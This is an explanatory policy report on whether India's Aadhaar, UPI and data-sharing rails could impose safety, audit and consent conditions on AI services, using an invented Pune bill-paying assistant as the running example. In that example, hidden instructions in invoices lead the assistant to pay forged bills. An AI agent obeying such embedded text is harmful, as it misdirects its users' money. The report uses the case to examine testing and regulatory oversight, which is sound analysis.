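# Public digital infrastructure as a means of setting safety requirements for AI services

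## What is digital public infrastructure, and how could it carry safety requirements for AI?

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) consists of shared digital systems that a state runs or sponsors and on which governments and companies build their own services. The G20 (2023), a forum of large economies, agreed under India's presidency to describe DPI as minimal digital building blocks that governments, businesses, universities and civil society can reuse in different combinations. "Public" can refer to public benefit and access, with public authorities overseeing the system. It does not imply state ownership, and *Digital Public Infrastructure and Development* (Clark, Marin and colleagues, 2025), a World Bank framework paper, allows for private as well as public providers.

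Most definitions centre on identity, payments and data exchange. Identity systems let people prove who they are. In India's system, Aadhaar, the state links a number to a resident's biometrics. These payment systems, such as India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) and Pix, which Brazil's central bank runs, move money between accounts at different banks almost instantly. Data exchange systems carry records between institutions. Estonia's X-Road, for instance, lets state agencies share data with one another and with private firms. *Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure* (Nagar and Eaves, 2024) gives X-Road as an example alongside Aadhaar and Pix.

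People in the field often call such a system a rail. *Decoding Digital Public Infrastructure* (Srinivasan, Sharma and Sarma, 2025) explains that the government lays the track, and the applications that public bodies and companies build are the trains. Somebody has to decide which applications may use the system, so a state could in principle set conditions for an AI service's access, such as a safety test, records that an auditor can inspect, or proof that users agreed to what the service does with their data.

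Many countries have some form of digital public infrastructure. In the *2025 State of Digital Public Infrastructure Report*, Fetter, Rao and Eaves (2025) examined 210 countries and found digital identity systems in at least 64, payment systems in 97 and data exchange systems in 103. They worked from public documents, so the count shows where systems exist but gives little information about how well they work or whether anyone enforces their rules. The World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) reports that 2.9 billion people, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia, lack a digital ID for online transactions.

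### India Stack and how an app connects to it

India's identity, payment and data-sharing systems are collectively called India Stack. By March 2026, the state had generated more than 1.44 billion Aadhaar numbers, and 691 banks were live on UPI, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026). UPI carried 81 per cent of the country's retail payments by volume. Its use has since grown, reaching a record 24.51 billion transactions in August 2026, according to official data cited in *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026).

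iSPIRT, a volunteer group of technologists, did much to create India Stack. HuffPost reported that many of its volunteers, including Aadhaar's former head of technology, went on to launch companies that used the same tools. No one owns India Stack as a whole, but its separate rails have owners. In an essay for CASI, a research centre on India at the University of Pennsylvania, Smriti Parsheera (2024) distinguishes rails that the government owns and manages from rails that it promotes but leaves to an industry-owned company. Aadhaar is a government rail, run by a statutory body called the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI). UPI belongs to the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company whose shareholders are banks and payment firms. Some of those banks are state-owned, but the government itself holds no shares. The India Forum (2026) quotes NPCI's description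 of itself as an initiative of the bankers' association and the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and payments regulator.

Data sharing follows a design called the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) and has no single owner. Under DEPA, personal data is shared with the person's recorded consent. In finance, licensed companies called account aggregators fetch a customer's records and pass them to whoever the customer has chosen. Under the Reserve Bank of India's *Master Directions*, the aggregator does not own those records and may not use them for any other purpose.

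Rails differ in how they admit private apps. An app such as Google Pay connects to UPI through a member bank and must meet the requirements of both that bank and NPCI, as Paytm's *Roles and Responsibilities of NPCI, PSP, and TPAP in UPI* sets out for Paytm's own customers. NPCI approves each app's participation and can audit the app or call for its records. UPI's information security standards apply both to firms already on the network and to those seeking to join, according to KPMG's *Unified Payments Interface (UPI) Information Security Compliance Framework 2025* (2025).

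A hotel or a financial technology company can register with UIDAI to use Aadhaar for offline verification, as described in UIDAI's *Offline Verification Seeking Entity (OVSE)* (2026). The customer shares her details from the Aadhaar app with UIDAI's digital signature on them, and the company never queries the central database. The Press Information Bureau's *100 Entities Onboard to use Aadhaar-Based Offline Verification* (2026) reports that at least 100 organisations registered within three months of the launch.

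### An access condition in four steps

An access condition is a requirement that a service must meet before, and while, it uses a rail. The operator is the body that runs the rail and admits or removes its users, such as UIDAI or NPCI. Applied to AI, the idea comes down to this sequence:

1. A regulator or the operator writes a standard for AI services.
2. The operator, an auditor or a testing laboratory verifies that a given service complies.
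3. The operator admits the service or refuses it.
4. If the service later breaches the standard, the operator suspends its access.

UIDAI already works much like this. Under its *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulations, 2025*, a company applies, UIDAI may check the submission, and it then registers the company or turns it down, giving its grounds within fifteen days. A registered company that ignores UIDAI's standards or refuses to cooperate with an audit faces a penalty after a hearing. UIDAI's *Application form for Offline Verification Seeking Entity (OVSE)* limits registration to two years at first and lets UIDAI terminate it for a breach. Neither document contains any requirement about how an AI system behaves, so an AI access condition would add new requirements to an existing procedure.

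An invented case shows what that might involve. A start-up in Pune sells an AI assistant that handles household paperwork. It is an AI agent, meaning it takes actions on a person's behalf as well as answering questions. A new customer, Meera, wants it to pay her bills. The start-up accepts only adults, so the assistant must first verify her age. It must then read her bank records to see what is due, and send the money.

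Suppose the government decides that any AI assistant with access to people's money must keep to its user's spending limit, log every action, and ignore instructions that a stranger has hidden in an invoice or email. The last hazard is specific to AI systems, which can mistake text they read for instructions. UIDAI, RBI and NPCI would then each write these requirements into their terms.

The start-up hires a laboratory to verify compliance. The laboratory gives the assistant several hundred invoices, some with hidden instructions to pay a different account, and counts how often the assistant pays the wrong one. It also inspects the logs. The start-up passes and receives a certificate.

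The start-up now has to be admitted to three systems. For the age check, it registers with UIDAI, supplying its certificate, its web domain and the address to which the data should return. Meera's Aadhaar app then shows her the start-up's name and asks for her consent. She can prove her age without giving her full date of birth, according to The Paypers' *India expands Aadhaar digital identity system amid privacy concerns*. To receive bank records through an account aggregator, the start-up must be registered and regulated by a financial regulator, or find a partner that is. This requirement, which is unrelated to AI, comes from an RBI definition reproduced in the blog post *Who are Account Aggregators* (inquisitivemind5, 2023). For the payments, the start-up needs a sponsoring bank and NPCI's approval. NPCI has been designing a protocol to register, verify and authorise AI agents on UPI,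 but the launch was on hold in September 2026 while NPCI awaited RBI's clearance, according to Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026).

Four months later, the start-up switches to a cheaper AI model without repeating the test, and the assistant pays forged electricity bills for Meera and several hundred other customers. NPCI suspends the start-up. The assistant can still talk to Meera, because conversation doesn't need a rail, but it can no longer pay anyone, so her real electricity bill will go unpaid unless she notices in time. Whether UIDAI and the account aggregator also cut off the start-up depends on whether the operators share what they know, and none of the four steps guarantees that they will.

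### How this differs from licensing, procurement and the state's own use of AI

A general AI licensing law would forbid anyone to offer a given type of AI system without permission. Under an access condition, the start-up could still sell its assistant to anyone, but it could lose the use of UPI or Aadhaar. The difference is greatest for services that can operate without these systems. For a company whose whole product is paying bills in India, exclusion from UPI, which carries four-fifths of retail payments, may come close to a ban.

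Public procurement rules also attach conditions to AI, but only to what the state itself buys. The Pune start-up has no contract to supply the government. Meera pays for the assistant, and the state can set conditions on it only through the shared system between her and the start-up.

Much of the discussion of AI and DPI is about what each can do for the other. Nagar and Eaves cite Bhashini, India's AI translation system, which the government hopes to build into its other digital infrastructure, and Singapore's Singpass, which uses machine learning to authenticate its users. They also argue that data from DPI could help to train better AI models. With Bhashini and Singpass, the state uses the AI itself and can choose, test and replace the system as it sees fit. It does not have that freedom with a private assistant that requests access to DPI.

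### Safety, audit and consent requirements

An operator can enforce some requirements of the standard in Meera's case more easily than others. Consent is the easiest, because users can give it on the rail itself. UIDAI has built the consent request into its app, so a company that skips the request does not receive the data. This shows whether Meera agreed to share her age, but not whether she understood what the assistant would do next.

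An audit requirement obliges the company to keep records and open them to inspection. Operators already have similar powers. NPCI, for example, has the right to audit UPI participants, and extending such powers to an AI agent's action logs would be a modest step. The logs help after something has gone wrong and may deter carelessness, but even a complete and accurate log does not stop an agent from paying a forged bill.

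Safety requirements concern what the AI system does or refuses to do, and the operator cannot see most of that. NPCI sees a payment request with an amount and a recipient, but not the invoice the assistant read or the reasoning that led to the request. The operator can still enforce some limits on the rail, such as a cap on payment size, which holds even if the model makes a serious error. For other requirements, the operator has to rely on tests that someone ran elsewhere, and the system may have changed since then.

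### The model developer and the company that deploys the model

Like most firms that sell AI products, the start-up in Pune rents its assistant's model from a developer, perhaps in another country, and adds its own instructions, software and customer service. The start-up is the deployer. The operator usually deals only with the deployer and may never learn which developer supplied the model.

UIDAI's terms show how obligations pass along such a chain. A registered company remains responsible for its verification work even when it subcontracts part of it, and must ensure that the subcontractor's operations meet UIDAI's standards. It also may not verify anyone on another entity's behalf, so a developer could not register once and share its access with every product built on its model. An AI condition that worked the same way would bind the start-up, which would then have to bind the developer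 by contract. A small start-up has little leverage over a large developer, and might not find out that the developer had changed the model.

This matters less for the harms in Meera's case, because the deployer decides whether the assistant can pay without asking, what it may spend and which documents it reads. Those choices strongly affect whether a hidden instruction costs anyone money. Other hazards arise earlier. If a model will help a user write malicious software, the fault lies largely with the developer, and a payment network that deals only with the developer's customers has little influence over the developer. In the World Economic Forum's *The international significance of India's Digital Public Infrastructure*, Amitabh Kant, then India's G20 negotiator, and Satwik Mishra called for certification of new AI models, which would fall on developers. They treated India's DPI as a source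 of design principles and did not propose making access to it depend on certification.

### What the idea depends on

The invented case assumes that a laboratory can tell a careful assistant from a careless one, and that the test result remains valid after an update. It also assumes that the start-up needs digital public infrastructure. But Meera could type in her date of birth, upload her bank statements and pay by card, and the assistant would do most of its job without anything from UIDAI or NPCI.

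An operator may also lack the legal authority to impose such a condition. UIDAI makes its regulations under a statute on the delivery of subsidies, benefits and services, and NPCI operates under a statute on payment systems. Parliament didn't write either statute with the conduct of AI models in mind, and a court might question whether those powers extend that far.

Mistakes in applying the requirements can also harm customers, who lose money when an assistant passes a test it should have failed. A wrongful refusal or suspension leaves them without a service they may have come to rely on, often without knowing why. Clark and colleagues count the exclusion of people with little digital access or skill among the main risks of DPI, even without an added test for AI.

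This would give the operator more power, since it would decide which AI products can reach most of the population. *Digital public infrastructure*, a study on the World Bank's website, states that governments which choose the technical standards for rails "effectively choose who can participate". In India, a company that UIDAI refuses may ask for reconsideration, but only from UIDAI itself. Parsheera noted in 2024 that NPCI was the only body the RBI had authorised as an umbrella organisation for payments, and that it was not covered by the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens demand records from public bodies.

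## Has any government proposed using it this way?

India's government has come close to proposing access conditions for AI, but has not done so in its published policy. It wants AI services to build on digital public infrastructure, and it favours technical systems that enforce legal rules automatically. However, its main policy document on AI, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), does not make access to Aadhaar or UPI depend on a safety test, an audit or proof of consent. A rule like the one in Meera's case would extend that policy.

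### What the guidelines want from DPI

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the guidelines in November 2025. A subcommittee under the government's Principal Scientific Adviser had written an earlier draft, which drew more than 2,500 public submissions. MeitY then appointed a committee to review the submissions and write the final text. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired it. Its members included ministry officials, a partner in a law firm and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of iSPIRT, the volunteer group behind much of India Stack.

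The committee discusses DPI mainly in its chapter on infrastructure, alongside subsidised computing power and access to datasets, and its concern there is cost. Developing countries often cannot afford to deploy AI widely, and the committee expects existing identity, payment and data exchange systems to make AI services cheaper and help them reach more people. It therefore recommends integrating AI with DPI "to promote scalability, interoperability and inclusivity". According to its action plan, it hopes this will lead to broader adoption of AI systems that use DPI.

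The committee also says that building on DPI can give AI services privacy, transparency and security by design, but does not explain how. DPI can enforce consent, as the Aadhaar app does, but it does not make an AI assistant better at spotting a forged invoice.

### "Enforces what law requires"

The passage closest to an access condition is in the chapter on risk. Ravindran and colleagues define a techno-legal approach as embedding legal requirements in a system's design, so that "digital architecture enforces what law requires". For India, they write, this means using DPI such as UPI and Aadhaar to reach billions of users, with privacy, accountability and auditability built in.

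The committee appears to support something narrower than putting AI safety rules into UPI. It advises regulators to use techno-legal methods for goals such as privacy, cybersecurity and fairness where policy measures already exist, so the architecture would implement existing law. In the same document, the committee concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law. Without a legal standard for how an AI agent must behave, a payment network would have little to enforce.

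The committee's examples are also about other problems, such as showing whether AI generated a piece of content, protecting privacy while developers build models, and explaining automated decisions that affect someone's life or livelihood. The example it develops furthest is DEPA for AI Training, which would extend India's consent-based data-sharing design to the personal data that developers use to train models. The committee expects this to make the use of such data easier to audit, but warns that the privacy technology can reduce a model's performance and that the design can do little about a model's effects after training. An access condition would apply mostly after training, once people are using the product.

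### Voluntary measures first

For most risks, the committee prefers voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and self-certification. It tells regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licensing conditions unless they are necessary. An access condition amounts to a mandatory approval for any service that needs the rail, so it would have to meet the same test of necessity. In a December 2025 statement, the Press Information Bureau (2025) described the guidelines as principle-based and not prescriptive, with enforcement left to each sector's regulator.

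The guidelines leave room for such an exception. Some voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures, and the committee accepts that high-risk uses in sensitive sectors such as health and finance may need additional safeguards. It makes the finance ministry and the RBI responsible for implementing the framework in finance. The RBI could therefore make a voluntary standard for AI agents binding and have NPCI write it into the terms for UPI. The committee does not describe this sequence, but the steps are consistent with the roles it assigns.

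It also suggests rewards for companies that adopt voluntary safeguards: government certification, technical help and entry to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some legal immunity. The sandbox proposal already works like an access condition, since companies adopt safeguards to get into something the state controls. But a company that stays out of a sandbox only misses a chance to experiment, which matters much less than losing access to UPI, the main way Indians pay.

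### The RBI's committee

In August 2025 a committee commissioned by the RBI, on a Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence (FREE-AI), recommended seven principles for the financial sector, including accountability, safety and "innovation over restraint". Ravindran and colleagues adapted all seven for the rest of the economy. The principles are too general for NPCI to use in deciding which AI services to admit, and as a committee's recommendations they do not by themselves bind payment companies.

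Ravindran and colleagues report that the RBI's FREE-AI committee recommended tolerating first-time or one-off errors by AI systems in finance, which would matter to an operator that wanted to suspend a service. If NPCI followed this advice in the case of the Pune start-up, it would have to decide whether an assistant that paid forged bills for several hundred customers had made one error or several hundred. Ravindran and colleagues add their own view that the rule of law is paramount and that enforcement should focus on preventing harm.

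### The Principal Scientific Adviser's white papers

Two white papers from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser go into more detail. Neither is binding. The Office describes its white papers as explanatory and says readers should not treat the views in them as its formal policy positions.

Jain (2025), in *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure*, applies the DPI model to the resources developers use to build AI. He wants common standards and access procedures to make computing power, datasets and models available to many more organisations. India has begun to do this through a government compute portal, which offers more than 38,000 graphics processors at under 100 rupees an hour. Jain compares this with a global price of over 200 rupees. He suggests starting with simple shared tools such as directories and registries, and adding consent-based data flows later.

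Jain says that access to these resources must protect privacy and ensure accountability, but he sets no safety test for applicants. He also warns that badly designed access systems can create new bottlenecks and exclude smaller institutions. A safety condition on the compute portal's subsidised processors would reach some developers directly, because they need computing power, whereas NPCI, which runs UPI, usually deals only with deployers. The condition would not reach a large foreign developer with its own data centres.

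The second paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, came out on 23 January 2026 (IANS, *Centre releases white paper on strengthening AI governance*). It gives DPI a larger role in compliance. The law firm AMLEGALS's digest, *Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*, lists automated checks, audit trails and low-cost compliance through public infrastructure among the framework's foundations. The controls would cover an AI system from data collection through training to its use in agents. DSCI's *Summary of Office of PSA's Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* (2026) also describes DPI as a way to automate compliance.

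This comes closer to an access condition than the guidelines do, because automated checks and audit trails produce the kind of evidence an operator needs to verify an AI service. But AMLEGALS and DSCI describe infrastructure that helps a company prove its compliance, not infrastructure that refuses a company without proof, and neither mentions cutting off a service that fails.

### Towards an AI law

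India's position on legislation changed after it hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The guidelines had proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026) reports that in April the government set up an AI Governance and Economic Group, supported by an expert committee. Later that month, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the group would advocate a single legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of large language models. Ravindran and colleagues had preferred to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

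S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said in early July that the time had probably come to look at separate AI legislation (*Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, The Pioneer, 2026). Days later he announced that the ministry would consult interested groups and begin drafting. Nadkarni noted in August that the law's form, scope and relationship to existing statutes were still open.

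In October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It would form the foundation of a "techno-legal regulatory framework" for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The paper missed its deadline, and on 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) linked the delay to a period of global concern over AI and encryption.

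A statute could set a legal standard for AI services and give UIDAI or NPCI clear authority to apply it, both of which an access condition now lacks. Until the consultation paper appears, it will be hard to judge whether the government intends to use Aadhaar and UPI this way. Vaishnaw's phrase "techno-legal" doesn't settle the question, because Rediff's *Government To Release AI Regulation Consultation Paper Within A Month* (2026) mentions it alongside deepfakes, and a technical remedy for deepfakes could be a watermark unrelated to either system.

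### AI rules in other countries

The Indian guidelines briefly survey AI policy abroad. The European Union has a statute that sorts AI systems by risk and places strict duties on the high-risk ones. Brazil has a similar bill, and Australia had been considering mandatory guardrails for high-risk settings. Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and offers companies testing tools such as AI Verify. None of these four entries mentions using identity or payment systems to enforce rules. However, the entries are only a few lines long and cover general AI policy, so they would not reveal a condition that a single payment operator or identity agency had imposed.

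### The case for governing through infrastructure

Olga Ustyuzhantseva, who researches AI governance and digital infrastructure, argues in an article for the Global Center on AI Governance that the most important decisions about AI often come before regulation. They concern who gets computing power, data and connections to digital systems, and on what terms. For example, a company that wants to build on UPI must meet its technical standards and fit into its protocols, even though people call it an open network. If she is right, the operators of India's public digital infrastructure already influence which AI services can grow, and an explicit safety requirement would add to existing terms.

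Ustyuzhantseva does not propose such a requirement. Her main concern is who can take part. Venture-backed start-ups and research institutions can meet the terms of connection more easily than others, and she warns against mistaking structured access for equal access. An AI safety test would probably widen that gap, since a small company would find it harder to pay for the laboratory and the paperwork.

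Government advisers make a more practical argument in the January white paper. According to the Independent Directors Databank's (2026) summary, they say traditional "command-and-control" laws are not enough for AI systems, which adapt, spread quickly and cross borders. Ravindran and colleagues point out that India's regulators have limited capacity and that no single regulator covers emerging technologies. They expect automated, standardised checks to reduce the administrative burden. This is persuasive for consent records, which a computer can check, but less so for safety requirements that depend on repeated testing.

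iSPIRT's volunteers defend the approach too, though the case they make concerns data. Shekhar, in *DEPA is India's structural response to AI's prevailing political economy*, responds to a debate over whether individual consent can adequately protect people when developers train AI on their data. He calls the question important and describes the DEPA for AI Training handbook as a draft for discussion. He also presents DEPA as a modular design that can evolve. If so, its designers could add safeguards later, but in the meantime people would depend on whatever protections the current version contains.

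### Thin rules and fast adoption

Critics doubt that the guidelines contain much to enforce. In *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, Sinha (2025) calls them "conspicuously light" on accountability and liability. He argues that the committee blames weak enforcement of existing laws but offers little to improve it, and is specific only about deepfakes. He also notes that the guidelines treat AI as an extension of India's digital infrastructure, which he thinks may help the country use its reputation in that field.

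The charge of thinness is a little harsh, because Ravindran and colleagues recommend amending the Information Technology Act to define the duties of developers and deployers. They also favour liability in proportion to a company's role, the risk and the care it took. But these were recommendations, and progress has been slow. According to Nadkarni, when a member of parliament asked in mid-2026 whether chatbots qualify for the legal protection given to online intermediaries, the government replied that it depends on the service and what the AI system does. An operator writing terms for AI services would therefore have to decide who is responsible for a harmful payment before the law had clearly done so.

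The government's own advisers also worry that DPI will spread AI faster than safeguards can follow. DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* reports that the January white paper called India's AI governance fragmented and reactive, and warned that deployment would probably keep outpacing safeguards until the proposed mechanisms were working at scale. The action plan in the guidelines puts integrating AI with DPI in the same medium-term stage as common standards and a national database of AI incidents, but doesn't require the standards to be ready first. Meanwhile, according to Nadkarni, ministries have submitted about 762 suggestions for where and how to apply AI.

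This worry in some ways supports access conditions, since they would delay integration until a service met a standard. But they would also give more power to the state and the operators. The preprint *India's AI Policy Landscape* criticises India's existing framework for specifying state discretion more robustly than safeguards. Letting an operator refuse AI services under loosely worded criteria would worsen that imbalance.

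In *From Guidelines to Law*, an op-ed on the planned law, Pattanaik (2026) argues that India should build on its public digital infrastructure and hold the state to the same standard as business. If access conditions followed that principle, UIDAI would require a ministry's AI system to be tested before it connects to Aadhaar, just as it would a start-up's. The January white paper gives a reason to hold the state to this standard. According to AMLEGALS, it distinguishes people who use an AI system from people subject to its decisions, and calls for specific protection for those affected by automated decisions in welfare schemes. Unlike Meera, who chose her assistant and can delete it, a welfare applicant cannot choose which system assesses her claim.

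## How does a national identity system decide which services may use it?

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) already decides which organisations may check people's identities against the Aadhaar database. By law, its approval depends on security standards and on the purpose of the check. This is India's closest existing model for setting conditions on AI services' access to public digital infrastructure.

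### One Aadhaar check, step by step

Suppose Meera opens an account with an investment app. The app asks for her Aadhaar number and evidence that the number is hers, such as a fingerprint, a face scan or a one-time code sent to her phone. The company behind the app is called the requesting entity. Its software encrypts what she provides and sends it to an authentication service agency, an intermediary with a secure connection to UIDAI's central database. UIDAI compares this data with its record of her and replies by the same route.

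UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) describes two kinds of reply. Yes/no authentication returns a digitally signed "yes" or "no" and no personal details. An e-KYC check (electronic "know your customer") returns a signed identity record, which can include Meera's name, address and date of birth but never her fingerprints or iris scans. In the year to March 2025, UIDAI answered about 22.4 billion yes/no requests and 4.7 billion e-KYC requests. These requests came from only 219 active requesting entities, connected through 20 intermediaries, though some of the 219 also pass on requests for other organisations.

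UIDAI records when each check took place, which organisation made it and what the answer was. Parliament of India's *Aadhaar (Targeted Delivery of Financial and Other Subsidies, Benefits and Services) Act* (2016) bars it from collecting any information about the purpose of a check. This protects Meera's privacy, but it also means that UIDAI cannot tell from its own records whether an organisation keeps to the purpose considered at admission.

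### What section 4(4) requires

The present admission test dates from 2019. The year before, the Supreme Court had called an earlier provision on private companies' use of Aadhaar "susceptible to misuse", as ThePrint (2025) recalls. Under section 4(4) of the amended Act, UIDAI may allow an entity to authenticate people if it is satisfied on two points:

- The entity complies with the privacy and security standards that UIDAI sets by regulation.
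- Another Act of Parliament permits the entity to offer authentication, or the entity wants it for a purpose that the central government has prescribed, in consultation with UIDAI and "in the interest of State".

India's identity system has most of what an AI access condition would need. A service cannot use it until the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) is satisfied that the service meets a set standard, and UIDAI can revise that standard without going back to Parliament.

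But the standard covers only privacy and security. That would include some tests of AI systems, such as whether a stranger can trick an assistant into revealing a customer's date of birth. Testing whether the assistant gives dangerous medical advice would be much harder to justify, because the advice has nothing to do with identity data.

### How companies qualify

Financial companies usually qualify through another Act, the Prevention of Money-laundering Act. In May 2026 the finance ministry authorised seven of them, including Toyota Financial Services India, after consulting UIDAI and the RBI and concluding that the companies met the privacy and security standards, according to TaxGuru (2026). Six days later it authorised five investment firms, this time after consulting the securities regulator, as Studycafe's *Govt Authorises Groww, Upstox, ICICI Securities and Two Others* (2026) reports.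 A financial regulator can therefore raise concerns about a company's AI systems before the company gets access, even though the government's formal finding covers only privacy and security.

Companies in other sectors rely on a purpose that the government has prescribed. In January 2025, MeitY's *Aadhaar Authentication for Good Governance (Social Welfare, Innovation, Knowledge) Amendment Rules, 2025* (2025) gave private companies a general way to apply and added a new purpose, "promoting ease of living of residents and enabling better access to services for them". UIDAI's *Circular 4 of 2025* (2025) lists the other purposes: using digital platforms for good governance, preventing the waste of welfare benefits, and enabling innovation and the spread of knowledge. The maker of almost any consumer product, including a chatbot, could claim that it serves one of these purposes.

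The procedure is more demanding than the purposes. UIDAI's *Standard Operating Procedure for submission and approval of proposals* (2025) sets out five stages:

1. The company applies to the ministry responsible for its sector. If that ministry thinks the proposal fits a listed purpose and is in the interest of the State, it recommends it to MeitY.
2. MeitY reviews the proposal and forwards it to UIDAI.
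3. UIDAI examines it against the rules and the Act.
4. If UIDAI is satisfied, MeitY authorises the sector's ministry to approve the use.
5. That ministry publishes the approval in the official gazette.

On the application form, the company must give three years of turnover, the number of checks it expects to make, a diagram of its systems and a justification, such as preventing impersonation. It must offer customers another way to prove their identity and run its Aadhaar software on its own premises or on an approved government cloud. None of the form's questions concerns how an AI product behaves. UIDAI's list of possible uses includes hotel bookings, online pharmacies and taxi rides, but no AI service.

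One clause in the form bars a company from becoming a requesting entity for five years after UIDAI penalises it for breaking the rules. The same bar can apply if the company's own regulator has disqualified it or its managers. If India creates an AI regulator with the power to disqualify companies, its decisions might therefore also bar those companies from becoming Aadhaar requesting entities, without any change to the Aadhaar Act.

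Approvals are made public, as in the Gazette of India (2026), which published the approval that let the skills ministry authenticate people. Refusals are harder to trace because failed proposals never reach the gazette, and the official flow chart shows how a proposal is returned for modification but not how it is rejected. Outsiders therefore cannot easily learn how strictly officials interpret "the interest of State", or whether they have ever turned away an AI company.

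### Audits that companies missed

Once admitted, a requesting entity must hire a certified auditor every year to inspect its systems. CAG's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a report by India's national auditor, found that only 106 of the 204 requesting entities in 2018-19 had an outside audit. UIDAI also had the power to inspect them, but audited only eight.

From April 2018, UIDAI relied on the accounting firm Deloitte to assess its partners' security. But each partner had to approach Deloitte itself and received its own report, while UIDAI was due to receive only a monthly list of the partners assessed. CAG recommended that UIDAI consider suspending partners that missed their annual audit, which suggests that those partners had usually kept their access.

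UIDAI had more success with a requirement that its own computers could check. In January 2017 it announced that it would soon accept biometrics only from registered devices. These scanners encrypt a fingerprint as they read it, so a company's software cannot store and reuse it. UIDAI extended the deadline from June 2017 to April 2018, then deactivated all unregistered scanners, so that any request from one failed automatically. It had also told companies to submit audits of their own software by the end of March 2017, but received none by that date.

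Most requirements for AI systems would be more like the software audits than the scanner check, because an identity request contains no information about how a chatbot behaves.

Oversight may have improved since then. UIDAI accepted CAG's recommendation that it audit every requesting entity, or appoint someone to do so, within a three-year cycle. In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, that it had engaged an independent agency to oversee compliance across the Aadhaar system, but it gave no audit results (Rajya Sabha, 2025).

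### Penalties and the Airtel suspension

Since 2019, an organisation that breaks the Aadhaar rules has faced a civil penalty of up to 10 million rupees for each breach, and up to another 1 million rupees for each day the breach continues. Only UIDAI can start a case, and one of its own officers decides it. The organisation can appeal to a telecoms tribunal and, on a point of law, to the Supreme Court.

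The best-known suspension came in December 2017, when UIDAI barred the phone company Bharti Airtel and its subsidiary, Airtel Payments Bank, from using e-KYC, according to BloombergQuint's *UIDAI Suspends Airtel, Airtel Payments Bank’s eKYC Licence* (2017). Airtel had allegedly used its phone customers' identity checks to open bank accounts for them without their informed consent. Some of those accounts then allegedly received the customers' cooking-gas subsidies.

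UIDAI suspended access before investigating. The Wire reported that UIDAI ordered the accounting firm PwC to audit both companies and said it might lift the suspension once it had the audit report. According to Scroll.in's *Airtel, Axis Bank fined for breaching terms of Aadhaar authentication*, UIDAI later told the Supreme Court that it had penalised Airtel and Axis Bank for failing in their duties as requesting agencies, but it was unclear whether Airtel's penalty concerned the same events.

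The case shows that UIDAI will cut off a very large company, at least temporarily. A suspension can also affect more than one part of a company's business, as Airtel lost e-KYC for its phone customers as well as for the bank. But the alleged misconduct concerned consent to an identity check, which is central to UIDAI's job. An AI company that handled identity data properly but caused harm in some other way would present a different legal question.

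### Offline verification and the Aadhaar app

Many services, like the Pune start-up, need only offline verification, in which customers share details that UIDAI has signed. The new Aadhaar app, which UIDAI launched on 28 January 2026, made this easier. The app can also compare a live image of the customer's face with the photograph it stores, so the company knows the right person is holding the phone.

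This route is growing quickly. UIDAI had registered at least 100 organisations by April 2026. Free Press Journal's *Aadhaar App Crosses 5 Crore Downloads* (2026) reports more than 200 by August, when the app passed 50 million downloads. Daily Pioneer's *UIDAI onboards 300 offline verification seeking entities* (2026) puts the total at 300 by early November. The rules appear unchanged since December 2025. On a page last updated on 2 November, UIDAI (2026) still directs applicants to the regulations "as amended in 2025" and advertises a "lower compliance burden".

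Admission is much simpler than for authentication. The company applies directly to UIDAI, without having to persuade a ministry or wait for a notice in the gazette. It does not have to serve a listed purpose either, because UIDAI's 2025 regulations require only that it verify people for "lawful purposes". The simpler process makes sense for privacy, since the company may not collect Aadhaar numbers or biometrics and never accesses the central database. But it gives officials less opportunity to ask what the company's product does.

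Registration is also required for only some kinds of offline verification. A company must register to receive a signed digital file or credential through the Aadhaar app, but not to read the QR code printed on an Aadhaar card. The Act's consent rules still apply to reading the code.

### Registration for the EU wallet

The European Union is building a system closer to India's offline one. Its 2024 regulation on digital identity requires every member state to offer at least one identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is an app in which people keep identity details and official documents and choose which to share.

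A company that wants to accept the wallet must register in the member state where it is established. It states who it is, what it will use the wallet for and which data it will request, and it may not ask users for any other data. The member state publishes this information. For example, an online wine shop could register to ask whether a customer is over 18, but it would break the rules if it asked for her home address.

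Registration for the European wallet is a weaker check than the prior approval that India requires for authentication. An Indian company has to convince a ministry that its use of Aadhaar is in the interest of the State, and it has no access until the government agrees. A European company has to declare its purpose but does not have to justify it. The authorities can suspend or cancel its registration if it misuses the wallet, but only after someone notices the misuse.

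An advantage of the European system is that a user, a journalist or a rival company can compare the data a service requests with the specific data listed in its public declaration. In India, the gazette shows which uses the government has approved, but UIDAI may not record the purpose of each check, and customers rarely see the company's application.

### An age check for a chatbot

Suppose a company in Bengaluru runs a companion chatbot for adults and needs to keep children out. It could apply to authenticate users against the Aadhaar database. It would have to find a ministry willing to recommend the chatbot as being in the interest of the State, and then meet the hosting rules or work through an existing requesting entity. The company would go through five stages just to have UIDAI confirm whether a user's date of birth was correct.

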